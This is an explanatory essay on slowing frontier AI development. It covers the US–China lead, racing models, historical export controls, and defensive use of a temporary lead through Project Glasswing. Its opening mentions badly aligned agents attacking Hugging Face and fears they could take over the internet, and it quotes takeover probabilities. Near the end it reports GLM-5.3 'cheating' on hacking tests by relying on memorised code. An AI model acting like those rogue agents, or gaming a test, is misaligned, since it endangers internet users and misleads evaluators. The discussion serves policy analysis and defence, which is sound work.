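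In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of badly aligned agents could behave. He worried that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted AI companies to admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

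He also said that democracies could slow down only so much by themselves. In the passage that Qian quotes, he says pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have" over China, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than that lead.

These two positions are difficult to combine because Amodei thinks democracies need one or two years, and no measured estimate of the American lead in 2026 reached even one. So by his own rule, democracies acting alone cannot gain that much time. He proposes increasing the lead through tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

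### When the leader slows, the follower may slow too

Amodei's limit seems to take the speed of Chinese laboratories as given. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The group put the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

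A small model shows how both figures can be right. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let G be the gap between the two countries, counted in months of progress at the frontier's normal speed. Each month the leader's work adds a to the gap and the follower's own research removes b. Copying removes a further kG, on the assumption that a follower has more to copy when it is further behind:

monthly change in G = a − b − kG

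Suppose the leader makes 1 unit of progress a month, the follower makes 0.4 units through its own work, and copying adds 0.1 units for each month the follower is behind. The gap settles at 6 months, when copying adds 0.6 units a month. The follower then moves as fast as the leader and gets 60 per cent of its progress from copying.

If the leader slows to a = 0.7, the gap shrinks to 3 months and settles there, because the follower has less to copy and slows down too. If the leader stops altogether, the follower closes the gap at a slowing pace and catches up after about nine months, compared with six if it had kept its old speed.

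The result depends heavily on how much the follower copies. A more independent follower, with b = 0.8 and k = 0.033, would also settle 6 months behind a leader at full speed, but would respond very differently if the leader slowed down.

| Leader's speed (a) | Follower that copies a lot (b = 0.4, k = 0.1) | More independent follower (b = 0.8, k = 0.033) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap settles at 6 months | Gap settles at 6 months |
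| 0.7 | Gap settles at 3 months | Draws level after about 33 months |
| 0 | Draws level after about 9 months | Draws level after about 7 months |

An observer could not tell these two followers apart from the gap alone. The AI Futures Project's estimate holds only if China resembles the first. The evidence for that is mixed, because Chinese laboratories combine distillation with substantial research of their own. Even in the less favourable case, a leader that slows by 30 per cent has more than two years before the follower catches up.

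The model leaves out a great deal, including theft of the leader's weights, which would close the gap at once. Copying can't really rise in proportion to the gap, because a follower needs chips and engineers to use what it copies. China might respond to an American slowdown by spending more or by slowing down itself, and either would change b. The model also omits AI's ability to speed up AI research, which could make a small gap grow instead of settling.

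The leader can also lower k. If better security and defences against distillation halved k to 0.05, the first follower would settle 12 months behind instead of 6. For this reason, the AI Futures Project suggests that a country that slowed its research while rushing to improve security might end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability.

### Ways to slow the leader

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A milder version would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies have to publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. The publication rule is meant to stop cheating, since a company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would have to give its competitors results it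 had paid for. Another option is to let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

The group's preferred long-term scheme is a legal limit on risk, with outside assessors deciding whether each company is under it. In the group's hypothetical example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under the scheme, if the United States also stays ahead of China. These figures illustrate why the group treats domestic pacing as second best.

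Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the United States can slow down without being overtaken because its real advantage is in computing power, which he puts at nine times China's. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast if both started from equal models. If the United States used up its lead on safety work, it could therefore match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips, or pull ahead again. It could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

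This is a good argument for not panicking over a lost month or two. It depends on export controls continuing to work, and on China not pooling its chips while American chips stay divided among competing companies. The second condition seemed to hold in early 2026, when Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, but an American slowdown might change that. The argument is also weaker on security, because nine times as many AI defenders won't help much against an attack none of them can detect.

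### Why close rivals take more risk

A country that could slow down without being overtaken may still decide against it, and game theory offers an explanation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. In the model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. With probability 1 − s, the winner's AI then causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

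When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d, the follower can still win if its safety level is more than d below the leader's. To prevent this, the leader cuts precautions until the follower would rather lose to a fairly careful leader than win with a very dangerous AI. The leader's safety level is then d/e, where e measures how much each team minds the other winning, or 1 (full safety) if d is larger than e.

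If enmity is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as disaster, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With a lead of 0.9, the chance is 10 per cent. Lowering enmity also reduces the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

The model therefore supports Amodei's wish for a larger lead, but it equally supports making losing less frightening. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, additional teams can also increase the danger, and better information about the teams' capabilities increases it too. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to cut corners.

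Real competition differs from the model in important ways. The model assumes that there is only one race with one winner, that competitors don't copy each other, and that precautions never save time. In the case of OpenAI's cancelled release, however, skimping on precautions seems to have slowed the company down.

Later models differ on whether fear of disaster would restrain the competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each side races however terrible the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving first and moving second. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out racing. In that model, a slowdown is harder to sustain when capabilities are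 hidden, presumably because neither firm can be sure that the other has slowed down. A government's choice probably depends on whether it thinks its own restraint would make disaster less likely. If it expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway, it has little reason to hold back.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei wrote in September that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace AI development. He gave no number, and neither did the people in Washington whom Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation.

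Qian thinks the fear of being overtaken is more psychological than technical, and that people sustain it by citing Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. People also point to famous researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

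In answer to Qian's question, the lead a country needs to slow down without being overtaken depends on how long it wants to slow down and how fast its rival can copy. With the invented values for the first follower above, a leader would need to be about 9 months ahead to stop for one year and about 40 months ahead to stop for two. The second figure is so high because large gaps are the easiest to close by copying. A government that took this seriously would put less effort into extending its lead and more into preventing theft and distillation.

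Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which kind of lead matters. One country can have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or more factories that use AI, and only some of these differences would let one side defeat the other. Bauschard also warns that a huge American lead might be dangerous, because Chinese leaders who believed that American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage might act against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort, while they still could. If that is right, even someone who cares only about American security should not want the lead to be as large as possible.

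President Trump rejects any slowdown. He said in September that the United States was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. He also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'*. In a post that Transformer quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

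Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, he says that Chinese projects would take the alignment risks American companies are trying to avoid, and that if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. This is a serious concern and the best reason for caution about slowing down. Trump and Bessent use it to argue against slowing down at all, but a country that is three months ahead can lose a week without falling behind.

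The Chinese reaction was hostile for a different reason. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation was partly true, because Amodei had tied the slowdown to tighter chip controls. Such measures would make Americans feel safe enough to slow down, but they are also the most likely to convince Beijing not to.

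### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect its models from theft and make them behave more reliably. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he called the delay a precaution rather than a response to an incident, and said Anthropic would extend it if the work was unsatisfactory by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering 11 days earlier, so it now had many new investors with an interest in speed.

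Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Amodei considered a six-week delay significant in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The effect on AI as a whole looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low, but the effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept doing research.

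Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a more capable new model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept the rule throughout the period when AI takes over that research. Amodei wants a law that initially requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland forecasts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

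The training delay of two or three days gives China almost nothing, because the lead is about three months. A delay of several months could use up the whole lead, unless Chinese laboratories slowed down too, by choice or because they had less to copy. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause if every country took part. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has had.

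## What happened when earlier technology monopolies ended

The United States has tried to protect a technological lead several times before. It kept the design of nuclear weapons secret after 1945 and later restricted exports of supercomputers, encryption software and commercial satellites. Each time, foreign competitors caught up or came close while the American rules were still in force.

### Nuclear weapons

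The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years and six weeks, from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Congress legislated as though secrecy could preserve the monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned exports of fissionable material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs require, and allowed the death penalty for passing on weapons data with intent to injure the United States. It also barred exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This cut off Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb.

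In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control the materials and facilities for atomic weapons everywhere. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and then setting up measures to enforce the ban, the reverse of Baruch's order.

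Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States was demobilising its conventional forces and would not give up its bombs without working controls. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and its own bomb project. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it. A country that expected to have its own bomb within a few years had little reason to accept terms set by the only country that had one.

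American experts disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last, and nearly all of them expected it to last longer than it did.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
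| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA repeated its last forecast five days before the Soviet test. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to predict a longer monopoly. Groves knew, for example, that an organisation he had set up controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful. A shortage of uranium did slow the Soviet project, but Groves had not accounted for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished economy to make up for it, or for the Soviet agents inside his own project.

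The CIA also trusted its uranium figures too much. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, which in early 1947 was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. So much calcium of that purity could only be for extracting uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. This was more than the analysts' estimate of Soviet ore reserves could support, so they concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. In the summer of 1948 they accepted that the reserves were larger. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* raised the number of bombs the Soviet Union might build but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first.

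SemiAnalysis made a similar mistake about Chinese laboratories' compute in July 2026, just before Kimi K3 came out. Both forecasts were based on a real shortage but underestimated how well the rival could work around it.

Gordin also blames vague definitions. "Having the bomb" could mean having a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were often still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Forecasts of when China will "catch up" in AI are similarly vague unless they name a test and a score.

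Congress started to relax the secrecy law only after the monopoly had ended. An October 1951 amendment, *Public Law 235*, allowed the government to share certain restricted data with other nations. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act permitted wider cooperation with allies (Holl, Anders and Buck, *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1985). In July 1958 Congress allowed transfers of weapon information and non-nuclear parts, and the next day the United States and Britain signed an agreement, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes*. Britain had already built and tested its own bomb in 1952, so the secrecy law had mostly delayed an ally.

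The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and was meant to prevent more. Other members agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

### Supercomputers and moving thresholds

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. That became impossible once manufacturers around the world were selling personal computers by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. It kept strict controls on supercomputers, which only a few American and Japanese companies made.

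Officials separated the two with a performance threshold. Exporting a machine above that threshold required a licence and often safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded what the buyer used it for. From 1991 they measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), much as BIS now rates AI chips by their total processing performance.

| Date | Threshold |
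|---|---|
| 1984, agreement with Japan | 100 million floating-point operations per second |
| 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops for the same countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops for the same countries |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, doubling about every 13 months. The levels are not strictly comparable, because the rules grouped countries differently over time.

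The US export-control threshold for supercomputers was often out of date. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee complained that the company's workstations now exceeded the limit. That September the administration proposed raising it to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), but it needed Japan's agreement, and the limit rose only to 1,500 the following February. In 1997 Congress slowed the process further by making the president wait 180 days after reporting a planned increase.

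The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of how to set the limit, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). It argued that the controls made sense only if some important military task needed a powerful computer, a hostile country had the skill to use one for that task, and governments could keep that country from getting one.

They used these conditions to calculate a range for the threshold. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer a hostile country can get despite controls, either by making it or because it is sold too widely to control. Controls below that level burden exporters without stopping anyone. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding military task that requires more than the lower bound. If the threshold is higher than that, buyers can legally get a computer good enough for the task.

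They put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They found a group of military research tasks that needed about 7,000, and a group of operational ones, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, that needed about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 could therefore work, but not for long, because they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. Better software would also reduce the computing power each task required.

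Goodman and colleagues advised the government to review the threshold at least once a year. They suspected that by 2000 most military uses would be possible on computers nobody could control. But they had about three months for the study, could not survey military uses fully, and admitted that whether a computer is controllable is partly a matter of judgement. Even so, the higher limits that Clinton announced in October 1995 were based largely on *Building on the Basics*.

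Their method also works for AI models. The best open-weight model sets the lower bound, since anyone can download it. In December 2026 that was Kimi K3.1 Pro. The upper bound depends on the danger in question. In July, Kimi K3 still failed at the hardest stage of a browser attack, which the strongest closed models could often complete, so a control on that ability could still protect their lead. But if open models follow closed ones by a few months, a threshold that officials review once a year will be out of date for most of the year.

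Goodman and colleagues also warned that the system could collapse if companies began building powerful computers from ordinary parts that could not be controlled. That is what happened, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. AI companies build their clusters in the same way, but the parts are advanced chips that few factories can make, so controlling them still has some effect.

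### Foreign availability as a legal test

American law has a formal test for whether foreign supply has made an export control ineffective. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which was still in force in June 2026, sets four criteria. The target country must be able to get the item, from a source outside the United States, in comparable quality, and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. Comparable quality covers function, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. For a country such as China, a sufficient quantity is enough to meet its military needs.

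An exporter can submit evidence that an item meets the test, and once BIS opens an assessment, the Commerce Secretary has four months to decide whether it does. If the answer is yes, the Secretary must lift the control unless there is a foreign-policy reason to keep it or the president finds that lifting it would harm national security. The president's override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the item. If the talks are progressing, the president can extend the override by up to 12 months. If they fail, BIS has to lift the control.

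The test has changed export controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2015 the Commerce Department dropped its control on plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, after finding that China could get comparable ones from a non-American source. It has since restricted some etching tools again.

The procedure is nevertheless outdated. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. It applies only to national security controls, and Congress repealed most of the law behind it in 2018. The replacement, in the *Export Control Reform* chapter of the US Code, states as policy that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". The government cited the chapter's section on emerging technologies when it restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. That section directs officials to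 consider foreign development and whether a control will work, but it doesn't specify how much foreign supply is enough to rule a control out.

Under the four criteria, the best Chinese AI chips would probably fail on quantity, because Huawei and its Chinese competitors make so few. An open-weight model can be copied without limit, so the decision would depend on quality. Anthropic's main objection to the June order, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things, would not have counted, because OpenAI is American. An exporter would have needed to point to a foreign model with comparable hacking ability, and there probably wasn't one yet. The four months allowed for a decision are also longer than the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December.

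### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key 40 binary digits (bits) long has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Under a 1992 arrangement between the software industry and the National Security Agency (NSA), companies could easily export mass-market programs only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else.

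The limit rested on the assumption that foreigners depended on American software. The mathematics had never been an American secret, since the US government had published a 56-bit standard, DES, in 1977. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Supporters later printed the source code of a newer version as books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

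Researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries in 1997, and 805 from 35 countries in 1999. At least 167 of the 1999 products used strong algorithms. The surveys counted products, not users, so they didn't show that foreign programs had replaced American ones. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and the export limit still worked for them.

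Faster computers made 40-bit keys useless against a determined attacker. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days with about 120 workstations. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The US government loosened its limits on exporting 56-bit encryption in 1998, months after campaigners showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could break a 56-bit key in under three days.

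In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to all but a few countries, after a single technical review. It also let programmers publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for open-weight models followed similar reasoning.

Officials eventually relaxed export controls on encryption because comparable products were available abroad, but exporters never gained a right to relief on that basis. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996, he exempted it from mandatory foreign availability reviews, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's review procedure still excludes encryption.

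In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the export rule, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old, weak export-grade keys. An attacker could trick them into using these keys, which left Americans vulnerable too.

### Commercial satellites

In the 1990s American companies led the market for communications satellites, and some of their customers used cheap Chinese rockets. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed in 1996, two American manufacturers helped investigate. A congressional committee later accused them of giving China knowledge that could improve its missiles. Effective March 1999, Congress returned all commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list, which the foreign availability test doesn't cover.

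Under the State Department's rules, a foreign satellite with even one controlled American part was subject to American approval. Congress was relying on foreign manufacturers' need for such parts, but the rule gave those manufacturers a reason to build satellites without them. The European company Thales Alenia Space developed satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one, Chinasat 6B, in July 2007.

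These satellites were less independent of American parts than advertised. Thales Alenia, a European company, had spent years trying to avoid such parts. But in 2013 an American supplier admitted that it had sold controlled components without the required licences, and some had ended up in Thales Alenia's satellites. The company then stopped offering the satellites.

American satellite manufacturers lost market share after 1999. The industry blamed the export controls, although a slump in orders and stronger European competitors also contributed. The controls kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but China continued to improve its rockets without that business. In January 2013 Congress let the president relax the controls, and in November 2014 most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list. The ban on exports to China remained.

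The Japanese AI laboratory Sakana made much the same pitch for its model in June 2026. AI customers can respond to it faster than satellite operators could, because switching models can take an afternoon, while replacing a satellite takes years.

### How the cases compare with AI

| Technology | What officials assumed | Expected lead | What happened | Later change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
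| Nuclear weapons | Secrecy and scarce uranium would hold back the Soviet Union | CIA: until 1950 to 1953. Groves: up to 20 years | Soviet test after four years | Sharing with allies from 1951, treaty against further spread in 1968 |
| Supercomputers | A few makers and buyers were easy to watch | In 1995, about two years before ordinary machines passed 7,000 Mtops | Ordinary machines kept overtaking the threshold | Repeated increases |
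| Encryption | Foreigners depended on American software | No date set | Strong foreign products were on sale throughout the 1990s | Most limits lifted in 2000 |
| Satellites | Foreign makers needed American parts | No date set | A satellite advertised as free of controlled parts flew after eight years | Partial reversal in 2014, but not for China |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, a physical ingredient that governments can count and withhold. They may be easier to control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. His proposal for a chip treaty modelled on the nuclear one relies on that concentration. But the compute needed for a given AI capability may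 shrink fourfold every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a simple bomb. A fixed chip embargo would therefore become less effective at preventing any particular capability. Belfield acknowledges that major algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his proposals.

Model weights are more like encryption software, because copying them costs almost nothing and nobody can recall them. But PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, while Kimi K3 needs dozens of AI chips, so chip controls can still limit how much someone does with a model after its weights are public. They do little to limit the use of smaller open models that run on a single server.

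Common rules look easier to agree on for frontier models than for encryption, because fewer countries make them. Encryption came from at least 35 foreign countries, far too many for a deal, while frontier models come from two. Two countries also made the best supercomputers in 1984, and they agreed on joint export controls. That agreement came under strain when European companies, which it did not bind, prepared to enter the market. It was also an agreement between allies to keep computers from third countries, whereas the United States and China would have to restrain each other.

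All four leads shrank or ended, so they are a biased sample. Other leads, such as ASML's in extreme ultraviolet lithography, have lasted much longer, and China was still buying Russian engines for some of its best fighter jets in the 2010s. Lithography machines and jet engines are complex physical products that depend on long manufacturing experience. This is a reason to prefer controls on chipmaking machines to controls on models.

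AI differs most from the earlier cases in speed. Gordin notes that no country has ever built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years, even though every later country knew it could be done. In AI, a follower can often reach the same capability within months and for less money. Congress first loosened the atomic secrecy law 26 months after the Soviet test. An AI control that protected a three-month lead and went unrevised for 26 months would be out of date for 23 of them.

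## Using a temporary lead to prepare defences

A lead of a few months is too short for most laws to take effect, but it can be long enough to repair software. Some researchers therefore accept that rivals will catch up, and want to use the lead to make the coming capability less dangerous before rivals have it.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when that capability becomes widely available.

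Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks such measures can delay the spread of a particular capability but not stop it, and that they would become more intrusive as costs fall. If a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

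Developers can extend the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, and researchers can extend it by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, which lets preparations start sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. It recommends adaptation alongside controls on AI, which block beneficial uses and become less feasible as more developers build advanced systems. A country can adapt without power over foreign laboratories, so adaptation avoids the main weakness of domestic safety laws.

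In cybersecurity, the plan begins when a developer trains a closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer gives defenders access first, so they can find the flaws, write patches, and get users to install them. If all goes well, most of the flaws are fixed before anyone can download an equally good model.

### Project Glasswing

The main trial of this approach began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that got the model instead, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

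The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

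Those 271 fixes did not prevent 271 break-ins, because Firefox confines web pages to a "sandbox" with little access to the rest of the computer, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla also doesn't generally check whether a flaw could be used in a working attack. But its logs contain good evidence that careful design can withstand attacks. The model often tried to escape the sandbox by a method that had worked for researchers in earlier years, and failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser to block that whole kind of attack. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

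Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, found it harder to keep up. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. It expected many more fixes because its policy normally gives maintainers 90 days, but some had asked it to slow down. By contrast, companies using an ordinary Claude model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

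*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the first group of partners included few organisations in power, water, healthcare or communications. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in those industries. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, so the larger programme still reached at most about one in a thousand of them. The benefits spread further, because a fix in Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs it. Since October, security professionals outside the programme have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

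### How soon an open model followed

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, an open-weight model came close on one important test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's V8 engine. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, less than five months after Glasswing began.

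GLM-5.3 was still behind the newest closed models. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, it was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. On a test with a six-hour limit, it completed 130 attack-building tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. For defenders, the comparison with Mythos Preview matters more, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to exploit the flaws that nobody has fixed since April.

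The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on memorised code, so such tests may overstate its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software.

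Toner had warned that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is close to an example of this. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier. Further post-training raised the ExploitBench score from 24 to 54 per cent. A well-funded group that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have tried something similar in private, and defenders would not have known that their time to prepare had run out.

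### When six months is too short

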